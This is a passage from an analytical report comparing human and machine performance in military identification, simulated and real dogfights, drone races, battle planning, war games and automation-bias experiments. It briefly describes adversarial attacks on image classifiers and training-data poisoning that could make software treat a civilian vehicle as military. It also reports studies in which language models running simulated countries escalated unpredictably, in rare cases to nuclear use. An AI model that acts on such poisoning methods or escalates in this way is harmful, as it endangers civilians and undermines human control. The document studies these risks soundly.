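Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and its score fell to 30% in snow, according to York (2024). York's Kyiv Independent article, *NYT*, relays these figures from Bloomberg.

This comparison is better than Murray's, but York doesn't give the number of images or false alarms, or say whether soldiers and software saw the same pictures. If the software's operators had set a strict threshold, the software might have scored 60% with very few false alarms, as in the last row of the table. York also doesn't give the soldiers' score in snow. Snow hides tanks from people too, so the human advantage in winter might have been larger or smaller than 24 points.

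Software that scores 60% could still help someone who scores 84%. If these are detection rates and the two miss tanks independently, both would miss only 6.4% of tanks (16% × 40%), so together they would find about 94 in 100. If the software misses the same difficult tanks as the soldiers, adding it would barely help. The two can miss different things, however. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, describes an early case from an American raid in which Maven's software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

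At about that time, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, and special operators in Somalia had at first found the software useless and disconnected it. But Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the software was about 80% accurate a week into its early trials. Both accounts could be right, because software that is 80% accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when real targets are rare.

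All these software scores come from old versions. Maven's developers have retrained it repeatedly since the first winter of the war in Ukraine, so the 60% score is a poor guide to what it can do in 2026. The human score is probably less out of date, though soldiers also improve with practice and better screens.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent public accounts mostly describe performance without measuring it. In 2025 the US Army tested AI-aided recognition at Ivy Sting 2, an exercise for the new command system described in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control*. ExecutiveGov reported that Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing the system, said the software performed well on single targets but that later tests would have to show whether it could identify several at once. His description doesn't give an accuracy rate, and battlefields usually contain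 more than one target. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

According to CSIS, the recognition software on Ukrainian drones used to work from about 300 metres away and now averages about 1 km in combat, with up to 2 km in the best conditions. That is a considerable improvement, because a distant target takes up very little of the picture. In an image 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 7-metre tank seen from the side covers about 26 pixels of the width at 300 metres and about 8 at 1 km. A zoom lens would help but would narrow the view.

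The extra distance gives the drone and its operator more time. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cover 300 metres and 50 seconds to cover 1 km. But a range doesn't show how often the software was right at that distance. CSIS also gathered much of its information from companies that sell such equipment. According to the report, AI on board drones in Ukraine was still limited to basic object recognition and tracking.

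Ukraine's Zvook network listens for aircraft with microphones, and CSIS puts its false positives at 1.6%. If that means 1.6% of harmless sounds, a station that hears 1,000 cars and tractors a day will raise 16 false alarms a day. These do little harm, because an alarm typically prompts a crew to switch on a radar and look. The same error rate would be more serious in a weapon that fired by itself.

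American experience with recognition on board drones has been worse. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about her book, Manson says this use of recognition "has not been successful". Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, and in the summer of 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the algorithms sometimes could. Manson blames the lack of success partly on late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different drones, so it isn't simply evidence of poor recognition. The task was also harder than the terminal guidance common on drones in Ukraine.

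### Snow, wrecks and decoys

Maven's share of correct identifications fell from 60% to 30% in snow, the clearest measured drop. Manson says that in early 2022 the software wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, because the United States had spent the previous two decades fighting insurgents. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee a minimum time for human decisions, says that Maven's image software was at first trained only on data from the wars in Afghanistan and the Middle East. *Point, click, destroy* adds that the algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The software had to recognise a shape it hadn't been trained on and also identify the tanks as already destroyed, so that nobody would attack them again.

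These accounts agree, but nearly all of them rely on one well-placed reporter, Manson. Two are reviews of her book, one is an interview with her, and ARI cites another interview, so they do not independently confirm her findings.

To fix this, American staff collected new satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms, and retrained them overnight on pictures that included the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. The retrained algorithms worked well enough to start finding targets. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore a temporary weakness if someone notices the problem and can gather examples, but the weakness can still do harm while it lasts. Zvook's developers need about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound to train their software, and during that week people living under the drone's flight path depend on other warnings.

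An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, dummy guns and elaborate camouflage. CSIS says AI can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But CSIS also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for recognition software and says they confuse both operators and algorithms. Both claims may be true of different decoys, and the result probably depends partly on whether there is a second sensor. An inflatable tank has the right outline but no warm engine, so a thermal camera may expose it unless the enemy puts a heater inside.

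Other tricks work only on software. ARI recounts that researchers stuck small pieces of tape on a stop sign in particular patterns and caused an image classifier to report a speed limit sign with high confidence. The tape changes the classifier's scores enough to switch its answer, but a driver can still read the sign. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the software learns to treat a certain civilian vehicle as military. These examples come from research, and ARI doesn't report a confirmed case of either attack on a weapon in combat. By August 2024 Murray was putting the software's score at 99%, but in the same conversation he warned that enemies would "try to spoof algorithms", according to Osborn (2024), in *Warfare Commander Says AI Will Dominate Future Hyperactive Battlefield*.

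ARI concludes that a person must stay in or on the loop, partly because people can recognise attacks that algorithms can't. This argument is good for the tape on the sign, but weaker for an inflatable tank, which is made to fool people. It fails if the operator sees only a box on the screen labelled "tank, 94%".

A high confidence score doesn't rule out a wrong identification. The formula divides 100% among the classes that the software knows. If a combine harvester happens to produce raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the software also labels it a tank with 94% confidence, because "harvester" isn't on the list. Developers can add a class for everything else, but they have to fill it with examples, and no collection contains everything a drone may fly over. They can also check whether about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct, but the result may not hold in conditions unlike those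 in the test. For example, if the test included no snow, real tanks in snow may look unfamiliar and score lower than the harvester, so raising the confidence threshold may discard the tanks and keep the harvester.

### What the picture doesn't show

A perfect test score on vehicles would not show whether software performs better than people where civilians and soldiers are mixed together. A tank has a distinctive shape, but often nothing visible shows that a person is a civilian. The ZIR module, a Ukrainian product that CSIS describes, recognises infantry, armoured vehicles and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. In Ukraine, both soldiers and families leaving their villages drive such vehicles, so correctly identifying a minivan does not establish whether it may be attacked.

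People on foot are harder to identify. A farmer carrying a rake and a soldier carrying a rifle may look identical from above. If 100 such figures look the same in the pictures, and 70 are soldiers and 30 are farmers, a person or program judging from the pictures alone will make the fewest errors by calling them all soldiers, and will be wrong about 30. A better classifier cannot reduce that number, but other information might, such as an hour of video showing a figure hoeing a field.

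Wounded soldiers are hard to recognise because they wear the same uniform as healthy ones, and a man lying still in a ditch may be dying or aiming a weapon. Surrender is more visible, since people raise their hands or wave something white. Developers could train a classifier on those gestures, but the drone has to be close enough to see them. In the picture from the camera described above, a person half a metre across is about half a pixel wide at 1 km and not quite two pixels wide at 300 metres. Software that locks on to a soldier at such distances can't tell whether his hands are up, so it would have to keep checking as the drone approached. This is already a practical problem in Ukraine, where a Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he had seen only drones until he surrendered.

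People also misidentify targets. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after those who ordered it mistook an aid worker's car for one carrying a bomb. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in the strike. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That is possible if software had detected children near the car in time. But a better car detector would not have corrected the fatal error, because the car was easy to recognise and the mistake was about what it carried and why the driver was making his stops.

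Human error rates in identification are harder to find than claims about human judgement. Soldiers failed to identify 16% of the tanks in the comparison with Maven, and under the Army's flash-card rule a soldier could get six of 30 cards wrong and still serve as a gunner. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the Iraqis killed relatively few Americans. That share can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody counted how many friendly vehicles the crews looked at and correctly left alone. It does show that trained people with working sights mistook their own side for the enemy often enough to matter.

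People also miss things because there is too much to watch. When Maven began, Manson says, five people in one team stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Software doesn't get bored, which is an advantage in searching that a short test with a few dozen clear pictures wouldn't measure. A key member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". He may be right about that attack, since friendly vehicles have shapes and markings that software can learn. But he was judging his own programme's technology against a single mistake he remembered, which isn't enough to tell how many other mistakes the software would have made.

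Some American planners would avoid the problem by deciding which ships are hostile before the weapon searches for them. As Manson describes their argument, in a war over Taiwan the United States could declare part of the sea a war zone, give merchant ships time to leave, and treat any that remained as hostile. The software would then only need to detect a ship, not identify it. This is far easier, and it may be reasonable in empty water if American ships also stay out. But whoever declares the zone is then deciding who counts as an enemy, and a fishing crew that missed the warning because of a broken radio would be a target even if the drone's camera showed their boat clearly.

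## Contests and exercises that set machines against people

Most contests between people and machines also don't require the software to identify its target. In a simulated dogfight, the only other aircraft is the enemy, so the result depends on flying and aiming. Machines have done very well under those conditions. Military planning exercises come closer to testing decision quality, but their organisers have published much less about their scoring methods.

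### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

For the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had eight teams write software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The trials ended in August 2020 with three days of fights, first against the organisers' own programs and then between the teams. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought five duels against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. It won all five, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account from the organisers' side.

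Banger had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The software had practised on billions of simulated dogfights. A billion one-minute fights would last about 1,900 years. The software learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually chooses the actions that earn more reward more often.

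The simulator made good aim especially valuable. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the rules from the point of view of the runner-up, Lockheed Martin. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a cone two degrees wide that pointed out from its nose. With d as the distance in feet,

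damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500.

The damage falls from 1 per second at 500 feet to 0.4 at 2,000 feet. At 300 metres the cone is about 10 metres wide, roughly the wingspan of an F-16, so a small wobble of the nose takes the opponent out of it. The software could adjust its controls 50 times a second, or about ten times in the 213 milliseconds of an average human reaction.

The software also received the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. The organisers tried to give Banger the same information through a virtual-reality headset, which showed gauges for range and closing speed and an enlarged outline of the opponent, but he still had to read the gauges and interpret them. He sat in a chair, which spared him the forces of a hard turn but deprived him of the feel of the aircraft. DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information unrealistic.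 A real pilot loses sight of his opponent behind his own tail or in the sun, and a real radar makes errors.

Heron's program won most of its fights by shooting head-on as the two aircraft first met. Banger, who had watched the earlier rounds, tried to evade these attacks, and in the last duel he survived the early passes by turning sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft were fighting. He still lost, and he never fired a shot in any of the five duels, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In a real aircraft, flying nose to nose at close range can end in a collision that kills the winner too, whereas a program that loses a simulated jet can start the next fight a second later.

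Five duels against one pilot are a small sample. Software with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still win five in a row about one time in 20. But Banger never got off a shot, which suggests the software's advantage was much larger. Lockheed's program, which had lost to Heron's by 16 kills to 4, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0.

People also contributed to Lockheed's success. A program that flies at random almost never lines up a shot, so it gets no reward to learn from. The engineers therefore used expert knowledge of dogfighting to add rewards for useful intermediate steps, and they designed the program with active fighter pilots. It had three specialised ways of flying and a selector that switched between them as the fight changed. Such fast control can therefore include a good deal of human judgement, supplied months before the fight.

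Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator at the event, fairly described the scope of the result: "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works." Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) compared the contest to a Second World War dogfight because the aircraft fought one against one with guns. Modern fighters also carry missiles and usually fly in groups.

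DARPA then moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the final month the X-62A fought a piloted F-16 over California, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the software off. They never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

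Officials withheld the score, citing national security. The programme manager said the aim was to show such software could be tested safely, and that gaps remained between simulation and real flight. Defense One doesn't report whether the software tracked the other jet with its own sensors or received the jet's position by radio. Receiving the position by radio would have preserved part of the advantage that AlphaDogfight gave the software, since an enemy wouldn't transmit his position.

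The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA, and one of them produced the closest thing to a public score. On 2 May the secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A and pressed a button to hand control to the software in 10 to 12 situations. Three versions of the software flew against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Kendall called it "roughly an even fight". He also said the software would have done better against a less experienced pilot, according to DefenseScoop.

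An even fight is a much weaker result than 5–0, but the drop may have several causes. Real sensors and aerodynamics are harder to handle than simulated ones, the pilot was probably a different one, and both sides had to follow safety rules. Kendall was also an enthusiast for the technology, and he was giving his impression of one flight. Still, an even result against an experienced pilot in a real jet would be a considerable achievement for software, and it is more relevant to combat than the 5–0 win in the simulator.

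Neither contest tested detection and identification, the first two steps of the engagement loop, as they occur in war. The software never had to work out whether the other F-16 was hostile, whether an airliner was nearby, or whether to fight at all. The results support controlling the aircraft from on board, as did Thirtyacre's finding that link delays ruin a remote pilot's dogfighting. They provide very little evidence about who should choose the opponent. DARPA's plan leaves that choice to a person, who commands the mission while software flies the individual aircraft.

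### Drone races

Drone racing also isolates flying skill, but the machine has to find its own way around a physical course. A human pilot wears goggles and steers by video from a camera on the drone. Swift, a system built at the University of Zurich with Intel, had to estimate its speed and position from the drone's sensors alone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained it in simulation, supplemented with data from real flights, and raced it against three human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Swift won 15 of the 25 races and beat each champion several times.

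This is stronger evidence about machine flying than AlphaDogfight because neither side received perfect information from a simulator. However, the course was known in advance, and the gates, unlike many military targets, were not moving, hidden or disguised.

In 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at an international competition for the first time, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), whose laboratory had helped develop the software. UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* reported that fourteen teams had qualified for the finals week in Abu Dhabi and that the human opponents were finalists from a professional league's cup.

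A person won the next contest, in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. The institute's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, against 12.832 for the Delft team, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026). Kim often let the drone take the lead, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

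In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, a researcher from the losing team told the Khaleej Times that Kim, the human pilot, won by recovering from trouble and flying on, which the AI drone had failed to do. She said unfamiliar lighting can interfere with the drone's camera, and air disturbed by another drone can disrupt its sensors until it loses control. Her team had trained the software with disturbances, but she said some problems emerge only in a real race.

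Neither the 5–4 score nor the 2025 result establishes whether people or machines are better. The way Kim won is more informative, because it showed that the machine was very fast when conditions matched its training but adapted poorly when they didn't, much like the recognition software in Ukraine when it was first used in snow. The harm from such a failure in a weapon depends on what the weapon does next. A drone might crash into a field, wasting some money, or it might lose track of its target, find another and kill the wrong person.

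The same event included a race between four autonomous drones. Two clipped gates almost at once, a third spiralled off the course, and only the fourth finished. Many proposals for autonomous weapons involve swarms, in which each drone has to fly through air that the others have disturbed. The race shows that a drone good enough to challenge a champion may struggle to fly alongside other drones, but one race is poor evidence of how often swarms would fail.

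### Planning against the clock

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and software at battle planning in three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first, planning was reportedly seven times faster, with no increase in mistakes.

In the second, DASH-2, staff received a set of targets, aircraft and weapons and had to work out courses of action for the strikes. They produced three in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported a 400-fold difference in speed, which is correct per plan, but the commander's waiting time fell by a factor of 120.

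| | Staff | Software | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans produced | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Total time | 960 seconds | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Time per plan | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |

The larger factor gives the extra plans the same weight as the first. They may be useful if the first plan fails or the commander wants a choice, but she can carry out only one plan for a given strike. A third figure comes from an official release, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025), which reported that machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, in under ten seconds. Three and ten don't give that ratio, so it must be based on a different count, perhaps of options over a whole session or across several tools.

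Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiments, described one that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He blamed the two-week limit developers had to build their tools, and said a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. An error like that is harder to spot than an absurd one because the checker has to know how the weapon works and what the weather is at the target.

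Checking the plans uses up much of the time the software saves. If an officer spends a minute on each of the ten plans, the whole job takes just over ten minutes, and the software's speed advantage falls from 120-fold to about 1.6-fold. If she spends more than about 95 seconds on each, the staff would have finished sooner, assuming nobody checks their plans. She could check only the two or three most promising plans, but someone or something would have to rank them first, and a plan with a hidden flaw may come out on top. Having the software check the weather itself would save more time than cutting its planning time from eight seconds to four.

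DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, compared people and software on quality as well as speed. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, along with six industry teams and one from the Air Force. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

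That comparison is between the best machine and typical people. It leaves out the average for all the software and the result of the best human team. Picking the winner afterwards also makes it look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans and every plan had an 85% chance of passing, luck alone would raise the top tool's score to about 93% on average. Luck of that size couldn't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but an ordinary tool's true advantage over an ordinary crew may be much smaller than 49 points.

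The human score is surprisingly low, since air forces could hardly operate if half of their planners' proposals were unworkable in normal conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people outside their normal training, gave them one hour, and kept them under pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other unfamiliar subjects. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

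Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. When time ran short, people forgot or misremembered parts of them, but the software didn't. This advantage would matter in a war if tired staff faced unfamiliar problems. But the developers of the best tool had reorganised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that the software could use. The minute that the tool took to answer doesn't include this preparation. Planners might have done much better than 48% if an assistant had prepared the material for them in the same way, or if they had worked with the real systems and data they use every day.

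The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers also added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. General Claude had given weather as his example of what went wrong in DASH-2. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant answers, but a plan that uses only real aircraft and missiles can still fail if it sends infrared weapons into clouds.

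A plan that passes such a test may still be unwise, for example if destroying one of its targets brings another country into the war. Producing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force uses to turn a problem into an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

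The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a full method for either experiment. To assess the results, a reader would need to know the number of plans, the scores of every crew and tool, who judged the plans, and whether the judges knew which crew or tool had written each one. AFCEA, a defence communications association, reported that three more DASH events would follow in 2026, starting in May. No results from them were public by early October.

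### Soldiers who interrupted their robots

The claim that people slow machines down in battle often goes back to a single anonymous speaker. The speaker was a panellist at an Army Futures Command conference in October 2020, which reporters could attend if they didn't name participants. The panellist described SESU (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit), a DARPA and Army programme that simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the virtual robots, which could recognise and deal with threats and targets on their own.

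In Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020), the panellist said that the soldiers "constantly want to interrupt them". He said that sending a picture of a target, having a person look at it and waiting for the button press was "an eternity at machine speed", and warned that an army that slowed its AI to human speed would lose. The article gives no figures for the delay, the number of battles, or how often units won with and without interruptions. Another researcher at the conference said his team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights, but he gave no results for human approval either.

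Smithsonian magazine went further in *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations*, reporting that the interruptions made units lose to companies with less human involvement. It cited Breaking Defense for the results, but the Breaking Defense article contains no such comparison. The closest statement in that article is the panellist's prediction about losing.

Even a measured loss would be hard to interpret. Breaking Defense described the simulated world as radically simplified and noted that AI couldn't yet do the same job in the messy real world. If the virtual robots almost never mistook a farmer for a soldier, their human supervisors had almost no errors to catch. In that case, p in the break-even rule was close to zero, and human review could do little but add delay. A fair test would include farmers, surrendering soldiers and friendly vehicles, and would count both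 the wrong attacks that interruptions prevented and the seconds they took.

Two objections to human approval, also raised at the conference, don't depend on the simulation. A robot that needs permission can't attack when jamming cuts its link, and a link is harder to keep open for clear pictures or video than for a short message. This is a serious problem for any army facing an enemy with good jammers. The robot could instead attack without permission, or withdraw and wait, depending on what would otherwise be lost.

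The other objection was that supervisors block tactics they wouldn't have thought of. Software that plays a game millions of times sometimes finds a brilliant move that no human player had considered. Breaking Defense added that most of its strange tactics don't work, which is harmless in a simulation that can be run again. A commander has one attempt, and the brilliant move may work only because of a quirk in the simulator. She has some reason to interrupt a robot whose behavior she can't explain, even if she is sometimes wrong to.

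Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who opposes autonomous weapons, objected to how armed forces would use such findings. He warned in New Scientist, as quoted by Smithsonian magazine, of a "slippery slope" in which the pressure of war would end partial human oversight almost immediately. He would allow full autonomy for only a few large-scale systems and ban it in weapons aimed at people.

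Russell was making a prediction about armies, so better simulation data wouldn't refute it. The same article includes a precedent. The United States opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, then adopted the practice against Japan after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of 2026, which includes the possibility that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, also fits his concern. But an officer can't use the prediction to decide what to do if the enemy's robots do shoot first. She would need to know how many seconds approval takes and how many mistakes it prevents, and SESU's public record contains neither number.

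### War games about escalation

Researchers have also used war games to study whether fast weapons could escalate a crisis by accident. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game put human players in charge of countries in a future East Asian crisis, with autonomous weapons on both sides. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

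The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons in order to signal resolve. Such a signal works only if the other side understands it. RAND's team concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, when an opponent's warship turns away to defuse a confrontation, software that sorts tracks by speed and bearing may register only a change of course and miss the intent that a captain may recognise.

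The team called its work exploratory, and one game can't show how likely escalation is. People decided how the game's imaginary autonomous weapons would behave, so the result partly reflects what they expected of machines. The game still makes accidental escalation between automatic defences more plausible than an invented example can.

Later researchers replaced the human players with software. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are several generations old, so the frequencies probably don't apply to current ones.

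*Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences Between Expert Humans and Language Models in Wargame Simulations* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) offers a better comparison, in which national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much but differed on particular actions, and the differences depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it. An army that tested one model and fielded another could therefore get a different level of aggression without intending to.

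Both experiments tested what software chooses when it is given a turn to decide, but neither varied how fast it acted. A model might make reckless choices at any speed, and even a cautious one might start a war if it responded to a false alarm before anyone could telephone the other side. To separate the effects of judgment and speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis several times with the same software, with a ten-minute pause before each attack in some runs and no pause in others, and include false alarms in both.

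## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

In the model of human review, the careful reviewer rejected 80% of the software's false alarms and the lenient one rejected 10%. Experiments can show where real people fall in that range. Researchers usually give people a task and an adviser, make the adviser wrong part of the time, and count how often people follow its advice.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alarm. More is known about errors of commission because researchers can test for them simply by giving people wrong advice.

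The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is better. A supervisor who distrusts all machines will catch nearly all of their errors but also reject nearly all of their good advice, so she will look excellent in an experiment that counts only the errors she catches.

### Random advice about simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a robot adviser that agreed or disagreed with them at random. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the robot responded to their answer,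 they could change it, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

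In the second experiment, participants would have done better after a disagreement if they had tossed a coin. The robot disagreed at random, so it was right only when the participant's first answer was wrong, which happened about 28% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second.

Participants had no good way to find this out, because they got no feedback on their accuracy and the picture no longer showed the answer once the symbol was gone. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Switching would often have been sensible if the robot had been that much better, but they changed their answers more often than not even though it had described itself as fallible. They switched 67.9% of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, so a plain label on a screen may have nearly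 the same effect.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It is closest to that of an analyst who has to approve a target after a glimpse of video she can't replay.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

People do better when they can check the advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had ten or seven seconds to compare features such as the tail and wing tips with a guide. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

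After advice from the algorithm, the predicted share of changed answers was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know more are better judges of when to use it. The 16% is the least reliable figure because it comes from the far end of a fitted curve, where there were few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A changed answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

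Many participants could barely do the task. On average they got 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do little better than chance can't catch many of a machine's errors, whatever their attitude toward machines.

The best recent evidence on future officers comes from the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave it to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, and the civilians got 52%.

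In the easier rounds, where the guide was enough to determine the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These figures are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower mainly because they include rounds in which the advice was right.

A supervisor can also let an error through by making the same mistake herself. When there are only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right. If first answers were right as often as they were during practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about one time in nine and civilians about one time in three. Cadets would then have ended up right roughly 69% of the time when the machine was wrong, and civilians 34%. The cadets are closer to the careful reviewer and the civilians to the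 lenient one. Both percentages are probably a little high, because practice had no time limit.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice almost equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures may overstate algorithm aversion, because they seem to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The number of rounds counted matches the total for easy rounds with AI advice. The study is much better evidence about following bad advice than about refusing good advice.

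West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, as the researchers suggest, but the comparison can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The cadets were also students in their early twenties, not officers whose job is to approve strikes.

People may trust software to recognise an aircraft but not to judge a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants advised by a robot often doubted that it understood right and wrong, and none wrote that they had followed it blindly. The reasons they gave may differ from what influenced them, since advice can sway people who then explain the choice as their own.

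No lives were at stake in these experiments. Real stakes might make people more careful, but they don't always. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite extensive contrary evidence and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches. Managers had years to check, yet believed that hundreds of these people were thieves.

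### Aids that ask whether a target is friendly

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadet results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but concern about friendly fire had led armies to test soldiers with unreliable aids long before. A combat identification aid is the ground soldier's version of aircraft IFF (identification friend or foe) and uses a microwave or laser signal.

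*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* examined over-reliance on and neglect of an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003), 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition using goggles that let through varying amounts of light and an aid of varying reliability. The sample was small, but a rifle range in poor visibility is more realistic than a questionnaire.

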